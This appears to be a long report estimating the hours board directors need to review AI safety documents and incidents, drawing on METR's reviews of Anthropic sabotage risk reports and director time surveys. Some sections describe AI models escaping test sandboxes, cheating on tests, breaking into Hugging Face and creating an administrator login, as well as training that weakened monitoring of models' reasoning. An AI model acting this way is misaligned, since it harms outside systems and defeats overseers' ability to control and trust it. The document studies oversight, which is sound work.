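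A director who tried to read much faster would probably understand less. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (2016), a review of speed-reading research by Rayner, Schotter, Masson and colleagues, concludes that people are unlikely to double or triple their speed, from around 250 words a minute to between 500 and 750, and still understand a text as well. One experiment it discusses compared trained speed readers, at about 700 words a minute, with untrained people skimming at about 600 and others reading normally. The speed readers understood the gist of easy passages better than the skimmers did, but had no advantage on difficult passages or on questions about details. Both fast groups understood less than the normal readers because they skipped many of the words. Eye tracking showed that they usually couldn't answer a question about a detail if they hadn't looked at the place where it appeared.

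Skimming is a poor way to read safety documents, because a small change of wording can matter a lot. A skimmer could finish the Fable 5 card in under three hours and have a fair idea of its main conclusions, but could easily miss a change like the rewording of the CB-2 threshold.

Geoffrey Duggan and Stephen Payne, in *Text Skimming* (2009), found that people who skimmed a whole text remembered its important ideas better than people who used the same time to read half of it normally. A director with two hours for a long card would probably do better to skim all the relevant chapters and then read a few sections properly than to read from page one until time runs out.

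### From pages to hours

The four cards compared above contain about 1.75 million characters over 966 pages, or roughly 1,800 characters a page. That is about 300 words a page, assuming six characters a word, including spaces. The average is lower than for a page of solid prose because the cards include charts and white space. A reader covers about 48 of these pages an hour at ordinary speed and 24 at half speed.

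The Fable 5 card therefore has about 95,000 words. At 238 words per minute, reading it once without notes takes 6.7 hours, and at half that speed it takes 13.3. The 186-page August risk report takes 3.9 hours at ordinary speed and 7.8 at half speed. If a page held 350 words, the ordinary-speed times would rise to 7.8 hours for the card and 4.6 for the report. Reading speed affects these estimates more than the number of words per page does. Someone at the fast end of Brysbaert's range could finish the Fable 5 card in 5.3 hours, while someone at the slow end would need 9.1.

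Reading only selected chapters saves much more time than reading quickly. The framework tests and cyber chapters of the Fable 5 card take 2.3 hours to read at half speed. Adding the alignment chapter brings this to 7.3 hours, a little more than half the time for the whole card.

In the yearly figures, each of the eleven cards counts as 235 pages if the director reads it in full. The narrower totals apply the averages from the four cards compared above to all eleven: 45 pages on framework tests and cyber, or about 115 with alignment included. Every row except the first also includes the sabotage report and the alignment risk update.

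| What the director reads in a year | Pages | Hours at 238 words a minute | Hours at 119 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two risk reports only | 372 | 8 | 16 |
| Risk reports, plus framework tests and cyber chapters of every card | 973 | 20 | 41 |
| The same, plus alignment chapters | 1,749 | 37 | 73 |
| Every card and report in full | 3,063 | 64 | 129 |

The bottom row depends heavily on the assumed lengths. The documents with firm page counts come to 1,649 pages, which take 35 hours to read at ordinary speed and 69 at half speed. That count leaves out five cards, a risk report and an alignment update, so the true reading times are certainly longer, but they could be somewhat shorter than the bottom row's 64 and 129 hours if the Sonnet cards are short.

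Anthropic's rules guarantee its directors only the material in the top row. At the policy's fastest schedule of four reports a year, the reading time at half speed would double to 31 hours. The second row better reflects the time needed for a critical review, because most models are released between risk reports. If repetition let a practised reader skip a third of the relevant chapters in every card after the first, the 41 hours would fall to about 35.

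Even the second row excludes the five policy versions, the quarterly complaint updates, and any second reading before a meeting. A member of OpenAI's committee can estimate reading time at about 2.1 hours per 100 pages of similar density at ordinary speed, or 4.2 hours at half speed.

The average also understates the reading load in busy periods. The Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 cards came out less than two weeks apart, and reading both in full at half speed would have taken almost 24 hours. Reading only their framework, cyber and alignment chapters would have taken about 12 hours, or one and a half working days, for a person who may also be running another organisation.

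### What directors actually receive

Public documents are only a proxy for board papers, which could be much shorter. Management might give directors something like a card's executive summary, which is two pages long in the Fable 5 card and four in the Fable 5.1 card. Either takes a few minutes to read. A year's reading for a light review, including the summaries of the risk reports, could then fit into a single afternoon. The length of the originals doesn't determine how much a board can safely leave to summaries, staff or AI tools.

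The directors' papers could also be longer than the public versions. The public version of the August risk report has redactions, and its page count leaves out the internal criticism that goes to directors with it. Anthropic also withheld sensitive passages of its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 from the public, but made them available to its technical staff and to an internal team that looks for weaknesses in the argument. Directors need such passages more than the public does, because details of how someone might get round a safeguard are often the best evidence of whether it works. Those passages are also likely to be among the slowest to read.

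Even when the page count is right, a reading time calculated from the number of words can be too low or too high. A chart with twenty words may take five minutes to study, particularly if a director wants to know why one model's score fell. The Fable 5 card, on the other hand, ends with a list of websites that Anthropic blocked during a test, and no director needs to read that list. The chapters on dangerous capabilities have many more charts than such lists, so their estimated reading times are more likely to be too low than too high.

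## How long specialists take to question a developer's safety case

In a questioning review, the director also spends time after the reading, writing questions, waiting for answers and deciding whether the answers are good enough. Directors do this in private, so the best public evidence comes from METR, which has questioned Anthropic about three safety documents and published an account of each review. METR gives dates but no working hours. Judging by the dates and the amount of work, a specialist review of one report probably takes 100 to 400 hours. A director who asks five good questions about the same report and follows up on the answers needs about six hours.

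### Ten weeks on the 2025 pilot

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as a trial run. It assessed the risk of sabotage by the Claude Opus 4 model, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. It names four authors and two internal reviewers, but many more people contributed. Bowman wrote in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the report took about six months and required talking to hundreds of people. Most of that time went on finding out basic facts, such as who would notice if the model did something odd, and whom they would tell.

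The official review began on August 20, 2025, when Anthropic sent a draft to a small team at METR. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team received the unredacted report, the planned public version, a draft of the internal critique, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that the model had not crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds.

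The team then sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions its judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or explain each one. For example, METR wanted to assume that Anthropic knew of no special reason why the test results might be misleading, and that the company had withheld nothing a researcher would consider essential. METR had used a similar list when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.

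After receiving the answers and the report, METR asked further questions in five areas. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, and what staff had done about a "deceptive AI" persona that appeared in early versions of the model. It also asked how the company had calculated the growth in training between models, how training might have affected the model's written reasoning, and whether any employee had made a complaint related to the report. Anthropic responded on all five, partly in writing and partly in calls, but METR could not directly verify the figures on the growth in training.

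METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts would differ. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. METR had done only one interview by the time the review was published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a limited check, but the method is good and a director could easily copy it.

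An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. METR defines a significant issue as one that adds real doubt about a claim without changing the main conclusion. The version published on October 28 listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues. Some of these 12 were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. Bowman and colleagues thought they could have settled some of the remaining disagreements with more time.

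### An answer that changed

The most useful exchange concerned the model's written reasoning. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic relied partly on that text for signs of bad intentions. The text is weaker evidence if training has discouraged the model from writing certain things there, so METR's checklist included the assumption that training had not done this.

Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the final version, Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and says it has moved away from the practice in newer models.

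The first answer seems to have come from miscommunication inside the company, which is plausible when the relevant facts are spread among hundreds of people. Reading the draft more carefully would not have exposed the mistake, because the draft reflected what its writers believed. The contractor gap was a similar error, but nobody outside the company asked the question that would have revealed it. In the first case, METR asked about a point on which it had already received a reassuring answer.

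The correction changed how far a reader could trust one of the main sources of evidence, although METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion both before and after it. Bowman and colleagues also credit the drafting and the reviews with supporting changes to how Anthropic trains its models. The correction took three steps: an answer, a request for the evidence behind it, and a revised report that METR then had to read again.

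### Three weeks on Opus 4.6

The next review went much faster. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic sent its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026, and METR returned a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3, and METR had updated its review by March 4. In between, METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, some of which took several messages to settle.

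METR raised eight significant and fifteen minor issues in its review of the February version. It dropped two of the significant issues and six of the minor ones in response to the revised report. METR published both reviews and recommended the first because it covers the report as Anthropic originally sent it.

Private answers settled three more points without any change to the February text, and reduced another from significant to minor. That last point concerned a scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff had then done a basic check of those tasks by hand and found nothing that looked more worrying than the rest. METR was largely reassured, but a reader of the February report would not have known about the gap.

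A developer's answer can also lower a reader's confidence in the rest of a report. METR had been concerned about a model's high score on a test of whether it could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. Anthropic explained that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the score, but thought it slightly more likely that the other experiments contained undetected errors.

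METR found other faults just by comparing documents. The 2025 report stated that its conclusions would apply to later models only if no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, because that developer's safeguards might be weaker than Anthropic's. The 2026 report omitted this condition. METR thought it should be restored, since part of the argument would be substantially weaker if the condition no longer held. A director who had kept the 2025 report could have spotted the omission in an afternoon.

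### A survey with a missing answer

In the same review, METR questioned a staff survey. Anthropic had written that none of 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the model's system card, five of the 16 had originally answered differently. Three thought it was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five, and METR understood that all of them had changed their answers.

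The survey came up again when METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. The company's models had become too capable for most of its tests in this area, so the survey had become the main evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) dates the start of the review to March 6, when Anthropic sent a confidential supplement that included the survey's questions and details of the follow-up. METR sent a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft review on April 14, and two finished versions on April 27. It published them in May.

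This time, asking about the follow-up revealed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the response as a no. METR wrote that the accurate result was fifteen negative answers and one missing answer. It removed this issue from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

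The wording of the survey was a bigger problem. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. Staff also read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and METR thought this framing might encourage them to answer that it had not. Neither problem was visible in the report's one-line summary, but a director with no knowledge of machine learning could have noticed the first by asking for a copy of the questions.

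METR accepted that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of research. A board deciding before a launch would have no record of public use to consider, so the quality of the company's own evidence matters more to directors than it did to METR.

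### What outsiders have done on biology

METR did not review the February risk report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, which call for different expertise. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses the biological risks of AI models, has reviewed an Anthropic risk report in a similar way. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes this kind of review as giving the assessor all the non-public data behind the company's judgement and answers to follow-up questions. Under its published principles, SecureBio discloses how long it had access to a model it assesses, which is again calendar time rather than hours of work.

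SecureBio's principles also say that a developer may ask it to remove confidential information from a public report, but not to hide poor results. METR had less freedom in its 2026 reviews because Anthropic had a general right to veto their publication, a right METR wants to end. Anthropic did not use the veto, and the only change it obtained was to the wording of one minor issue in the Opus 4.6 review.

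The Mythos 5.1 review shows how much outsiders can learn without private access. It agreed that the model probably had not reached CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but found that the judgement might rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. On a biological design test, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). The review priced both and estimated that the humans' resources were worth two to ten times as much as the model's. If so, the model might have scored higher with a bigger budget. Public information could not settle this, so a director would have to ask Anthropic.

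### From dates to hours

Calendar time overstates the work in a review, because reviewers spend much of that time waiting for replies. METR says of each review that Anthropic shared material with a small team. The hours in the table are based on an assumed team of two to four people, each spending a quarter to half of a 40-hour week on the review.

| METR review | Dates | Weeks | Significant issues, before and after revision | Minor issues, before and after revision | Estimated hours |
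|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot report | August 20 to October 28, 2025 | 10 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 | 200–800 |
| Opus 4.6 report | February 11 to March 4, 2026 | 3 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 | 60–240 |
| Section on automated research | March 6 to April 27, 2026 | 7.4 | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 | 150–590 |

The figure in the last row is almost certainly too high. It concerns a single section of a report, and METR could reuse answers from the Opus 4.6 review. The pilot probably took longer than a repeat would, since Bowman said it took a few attempts to work out what METR should ask for and which files to share.

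The Opus 4.6 review is the easiest to check by adding up the tasks. Reading the 53-page report and the 212-page system card takes about 11 hours per person at the slower pace used earlier, or 22 to 44 hours for two to four people. The other hours have to be assumed: one to three for each of 25 questions, including studying the reply, one or two for each of the 26 points in the written review, and 20 to 50 in all for meetings, the second version and checks before publication. The total is roughly 90 to 220 hours, close to the estimate from the dates.

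That report covered only one kind of risk. A full risk report also covers weapons and automated research, so doubling the upper figure is reasonable, which gives a working range of 100 to 400 hours a report, with 200 as a central guess. The assumptions about team size and hours per task could easily be wrong by half, but even half the lower figure, 50 hours, would be more than a full working week.

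Testing safeguards or models takes further time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions that a member of METR's staff spent three weeks, or about 120 hours if the work was full-time, testing one of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, published by Anthropic in 2023, reports that the company spent more than 150 hours over six months working with leading biosecurity experts to examine what a model could reveal about biological weapons. Neither figure includes time spent reviewing a written safety case.

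Future reviews may also take longer than these three. METR wrote that if it had not had outside evidence on Opus 4.6, it would probably have requested much more information about automated research and might have rated some of the problems as critical. As models become more capable, reviewers will have less reason to assume that the risk is "very low" regardless of a report's weaknesses.

### What a director can copy

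A director who tried to match METR's review of two to four risk reports a year would need 200 to 1,600 hours. Even the low figure is five weeks of full-time work, and few directors have METR's expertise. But some of the faults METR uncovered by asking questions could have been found without a specialist or 200 hours of work.

Several came from plain questions about completeness, such as whether everyone answered the survey, whether the scan covered every task, and which of the company's experiments had problems that the report leaves out. The question about the model's reasoning is harder for a layperson, who would not know that training could make that reasoning less reliable. But METR published its checklist, so a director can ask management to complete it for each new report and explain any answer that has changed.

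Directors should also ask for the evidence behind some of the reassuring answers. "Negligible" and "none of the participants" sounded final, but both turned out to be wrong or incomplete once METR asked for details. A director can't do this for every claim, so it makes sense to choose the few on which the conclusion depends most. METR complained that the pilot report did not make clear which evidence was critical, so directors could first ask management which finding would change the decision if it were wrong.

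Suppose a director picks five questions for each risk report and allows two rounds of answers, spending half an hour on each question per round. That takes five hours. An hour's conversation with an employee who knows the subject but did not write the answers brings the total to six. The August risk report takes 7.8 hours to read at the slower pace, so questioning adds about three-quarters to the reading time. For two to four reports a year, questioning would take 12 to 24 hours. Directors who divide the questions among themselves could cover more of them in the same time, provided they also share the answers.

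Boards may find it harder to fit in the wait for a review than the hours of work. On Opus 4.6, METR took two weeks to produce a full set of criticisms, and Anthropic took six more days to revise the report. That was the only one of the three reviews to finish within the 30 days that Anthropic's policy now gives outside reviewers. A board that receives its papers a week before a meeting has time for one round of questions, and one round on the model's reasoning would have produced the wrong answer. Directors need either earlier papers or the power to make management wait if they are to get a second round before the decision. OpenAI's committee has used that power when it wanted more information.

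## What incident reviews demand of a board

A director needs about 3 hours for a light review of a serious incident, 18 for a questioning review and 88 for a full one. Incidents can happen in any week. In the past twelve months, Anthropic disclosed enough serious incidents for three reviews, and OpenAI enough for one to three. Much of the work comes in the first two weeks, when information about the incident is least reliable.

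### Anthropic's missing filters

Anthropic's search of the contractors' transcripts made the gap in its biological filters seem less alarming, so a director's main task was to judge that search. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the eleven months, across about 133 million exchanges. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts.

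That left 348 red-teaming transcripts unread, which is the weak point in the search. The Next Web points to a footnote in which Anthropic accepts that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. A person in that role could ask dangerous questions all day without looking out of place. If four of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had come from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have missed all four about 72% of the time. A director who knows no biology could have asked for the unread transcripts to be read, which would take one employee about 29 hours at five minutes each.

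The director would also want to know how often Sonnet 5 misses a dangerous conversation, and whether the vendors have improved their vetting. Many vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers that the CB-1 safeguards are meant to stop. The most valuable question is probably what else an "internal use" flag turns off.

A second failure involved the same group of vendors. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and were using the models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the blocking biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. A board that considered this failure and the filter gap together might have asked who at Anthropic was responsible for the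 vendors, instead of only approving a separate repair for each.

Directors then had to decide whether the repairs were enough, whether to correct the February risk report, and whether to bring in an outside reviewer. The gap closed in April, and Anthropic published its correction on August 14. Only directors who heard about the gap before the August report could press for an earlier correction, and those who heard in April had four months to do so. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of that report but had not, and thezvi would want it to request one next time.

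### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests escaped the isolated systems meant to contain them. Looking for ways to cheat on the tests, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and into part of OpenAI's own research network. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

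| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a committee member could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed models exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing, unless someone passed the news on |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and later resumed testing | Ask who had approved the restart, and on what evidence |
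| July 10–13 | The models attacked Hugging Face | Nothing, because OpenAI had not noticed |
| July 19–20 | A security alert exposed the activity, and OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face | Ask what was still running and who could stop it |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack | Check the statement against what staff knew |
| July 29 to August 16 | Outside researchers visited OpenAI three times | Ask what they had not been able to examine |
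| August 26 | OpenAI and METR published their reports | Read both, and settle the conditions for resuming paused work |

The mistake that matters most to directors came before the attack, when the leaders who handled the July 5 incident let testing resume without understanding the problem. They did not know what the other team had seen in May. If a committee member had asked them that week whether it was safe to restart, they would have given an honest answer based on incomplete information.

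A better question would have been which tests were running without monitoring. OpenAI already used software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI later concluded that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. A committee needs no technical knowledge to ask for a list of unmonitored tests, and could ask for a new one every quarter.

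In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) put the review under the oversight of the Safety and Security Committee and promised the committee regular briefings on the emergency controls and their effects. Facts kept changing in the weeks that followed. On July 28 the company added that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, in a separate test, an internal model from the same family as Astra had used material left behind by earlier agents to create a new administrator login. Both statements can be true, but a committee member who remembered only the first might have thought that the incident had no bearing on Astra, which OpenAI was about to bring forward for release.

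The hardest decision was when to resume training. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it planned to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. The company described the cost and delay as significant. Pressure to restart grows each week, whether or not the repairs work, so directors would do well to agree on the conditions for restarting during the first week of a pause.

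OpenAI also wrote new emergency rules. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No board can meet that quickly, so its role is to approve the rule beforehand and find out afterwards whether anyone hesitated to follow it.

In the same month, OpenAI gave the work of its Preparedness team, which planned for extreme risks, to other groups. According to Calcalist, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said this would integrate safety more deeply with research and development. That may be right, but a committee member would have needed to find out who was now responsible for each risk, in the middle of an incident that had worsened because one team did not know what another had seen.

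### What the outside investigators covered

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. That was far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

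The independent investigators learned a great deal about why the models behaved as they did. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the agreement with OpenAI left out: whether the safeguards worked, how far the break-in reached, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were any good. A committee deciding whether to resume training needs to know these things. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account of what the models had done on both networks, but to judge the repairs, the committee would have had to rely on OpenAI's staff or commission another review.

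METR also discloses that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, and that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this worry affected some drafting decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. A committee member could reasonably ask to speak to the investigators without OpenAI's managers present.

### A letter to the committee

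Six weeks after those reports came out, the Safety and Security Committee received the letter of complaint from Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They also addressed it to the company's Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, which the committee oversaw, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

OpenAI said the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face (*Controversy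 swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

Korbak reports being told, in conversation, not in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Wang was told the reason was opening an executive's email. Wang says the company had granted the access for recruiting and the IT department failed to remove it when asked. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues say that Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

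The letter is four pages long and takes about ten minutes to read, but a committee member might need ten hours to find out whether it is right: three interviewing the researchers, two with the company's investigators and their files, three with current staff, and two discussing the findings with colleagues. Balesni was reportedly coordinating this work with board members, so the committee would first have to check whether any of its own members was a witness.

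The committee could act on some of the letter's requests without deciding who is right about the dismissals. The researchers want OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's September promise of ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators, and to write clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help even if all of OpenAI's allegations are true, because they would make any future violation easier to prove.

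### How many incidents in a year

A serious incident here is a safeguard failure that exposed people or systems outside the company. By that definition, Anthropic disclosed five serious incidents in the twelve months to December 2026: the filter gap, the contractors' key, and three cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. A board would probably review those three cases together, making three reviews in total.

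OpenAI disclosed one incident, at Hugging Face, that clearly qualifies. The Next Web mentions two more OpenAI models that escaped their tests, so the count could be as high as three. Neither count includes customers' misuse of models, such as the hacking cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). Security staff deal with those cases routinely, and few would need a director's attention.

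Smaller failures also take time. In the August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its training process had repeatedly had access to models' written reasoning when calculating rewards, a version of the problem METR had asked about in 2025. This affected 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. More than once, the company believed it had fixed almost all the sources of the problem, then found others. It also disclosed that a bug had trained a model to misbehave, after which the company restarted part of the training, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had gone unmonitored. An hour of questions on each failure might be enough, but a director who had previously been told that a problem was fixed would have good reason to ask for proof.

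These counts depend on how hard companies look as well as how often things go wrong. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, in which it found its three break-ins. thezvi asks why Anthropic had not noticed them earlier. An incident at one developer can therefore create work for every other developer's board.

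Members of Congress have already asked Anthropic some of the questions its directors should ask. In a follow-up letter published by Casar's office, they asked whether the company could now confirm that there were only three incidents, whether anyone had warned it beforehand, and how close one model had come to obtaining money. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of precautions. A director should ask a few months later how many have done so.

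### Deadlines for telling the authorities

California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, sets the deadline for a first report according to the harm.

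| Rule | Type of incident | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

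The EU Code also calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

Whether the Hugging Face break-in met either definition is a question for lawyers, partly because the main model involved was never on the market. If it did, a board would have had little time. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on July 20. A five-day deadline from that date would have fallen on July 25, before METR's researchers had arrived, and a fifteen-day deadline on August 4, the day before their second visit. The full report came out on August 26.

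Neither set of rules requires directors to approve these notices, so a board could leave them to management and read them afterwards. That saves time but carries some risk, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and early accounts of an incident are often wrong. The filter gap probably triggered none of these deadlines, because Anthropic found no resulting harm. Directors have to set their own deadlines for reviewing incidents like that.

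### Boeing's five months

AI companies have not published how long their directors spend on an incident, so the best comparison comes from another industry. In April 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people, Boeing's board set up a committee to examine how the company designed and built aeroplanes. The committee's four outside directors, led by the retired admiral Edmund Giambastiani, spent about five months interviewing employees, safety experts and executives from other industries, and reported in September. They recommended, among other things, a permanent board committee on safety. A Delaware court later let shareholders sue over the board's oversight before the crashes.

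The committee studied Boeing's processes and left the causes of the crashes to accident investigators. At an AI company, engineers would similarly reconstruct events while directors asked why nobody stopped them. When Boeing announced the results, it did not say how many hours the directors had worked. Four hours a week is a cautious assumption for people with other jobs, with two hours spent in meetings, one reading and one interviewing. Over 22 weeks, that comes to 88 hours per director.

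METR's investigation offers a rough check. Its specialists each spent six eight-hour days on site, or 48 hours, not counting time spent writing, and they looked only at the models' behaviour. A director who wanted an independent view of the safeguards, the repairs and the management failures could easily need twice as long.

### Hours per incident

The questioning review in the table follows the Hugging Face timetable. It allows for reading 100 pages of reports at the slower speed, a one-hour briefing in each of the five weeks between discovery and publication, and six hours of questions, the same as for a risk report. It also allows three hours for deciding when to resume work and checking the repairs later.

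| Hours for one director | Light | Questioning | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.5 | 4 | 22 |
| Briefings and meetings | 1.5 | 5 | 44 |
| Questions and interviews | 0.5 | 6 | 22 |
| Decision and follow-up | 0.5 | 3 | Included in meetings |
| Total | 3 | 18 | 88 |

The full figure depends almost entirely on the assumed four hours a week. Two hours a week would give 44 hours, and a full working day each week would give 176. The questioning figure varies less. If the investigation lasted ten weeks instead of five, extra briefings would raise it to 23 hours. The filter gap would need only about 11 hours, because a director would already have read about it in the risk report and two briefings would probably be enough. An inquiry into a complaint like the researchers' letter is separate and adds about ten hours.

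A director would spend about six and a half of the 18 hours in the first 15 days, on three briefings, one round of questions and a conversation with an employee close to the events. That is less than one working day, but the director has to find the time at short notice, while everyone who can answer the questions is busy dealing with the incident.

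## How many hours an outside director has

An outside director of a large public company spends about 300 hours a year on one board, and that time has to cover everything from the accounts to the chief executive's pay. That leaves an ordinary director about 13 hours a year for catastrophic risk, and a member of a board safety committee about 68. Frontier developers have published very little about their directors' hours, so these estimates rest mainly on surveys of directors elsewhere, plus a rough figure in an OpenAI tax return.

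### What directors report

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US body for board members, has asked directors about their hours for many years. Sikora (2025), in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, reports that the time independent directors spend rose over the last decade from less than 250 hours a year to more than 300. The article doesn't give a sample size or define board work. In NACD's survey of about 2015, directors reported an average of 248 hours, including travel, according to JD Supra's *NACD Governance Survey Reports On Top Board Priorities*.

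The increase may be smaller than it looks. NACD (2014) reported an average of 278 hours from more than 1,000 directors about a year before the 248-hour figure. A rise from 278 to 300 is 8%, compared with 21% from 248. Directors probably didn't cut 30 hours from their work in a single year, so some of the difference must come from which directors answered the surveys.

In a 2023 survey by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart, directors reported spending an average of 278 hours a year on their most complex board, including travel. The average was 321 hours for public companies and 150 for private ones. Only 95 people answered that question, and the three averages imply that about 71 of them served on public boards and 24 on private ones.

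A year later, Spencer Stuart (2024) asked all 751 of its US respondents and got much lower averages: 200 hours overall, 242 for public companies and 148 for private ones. The firm warns that the samples differ too much in size to treat this as a decline. The survey again counted travel, meetings and preparation, as well as contact with managers and other directors outside meetings. Because the sample is larger, 242 hours is a better estimate than 321 for a director on a typical public board.

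*Time Commitment*, from Egon Zehnder, another search firm, reports that most respondents put a directorship at 20 to 40 days a year, "plus/minus 20 days", which makes the full range 0 to 60 days. Chairs need 40 to 60 days.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | What counted as board work | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACD | 2014 | More than 1,000 directors | "Board responsibilities" | 278 |
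| Sikora, for NACD | 2025 | Independent directors, number not given | Not given | More than 300 |
| Spencer Stuart | 2023 | 95 directors | Meetings, preparation, travel | 278 (public 321, private 150) |
| Spencer Stuart | 2024 | 751 US directors | The same, plus contact outside meetings | 200 (public 242, private 148) |
| Egon Zehnder | Not given | Not given | Meetings, preparation, informal conversations "and more" | 160–320, at eight hours a day |

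All these figures are directors' own estimates, and few directors are likely to keep timesheets. A director has good reason to remember the job as demanding, since investors and courts may later ask how attentive the board was. Directors who answer surveys are probably also more diligent than those who ignore them. Both biases would make the averages too high. Forgotten phone calls and emails would lower the averages, but probably by less.

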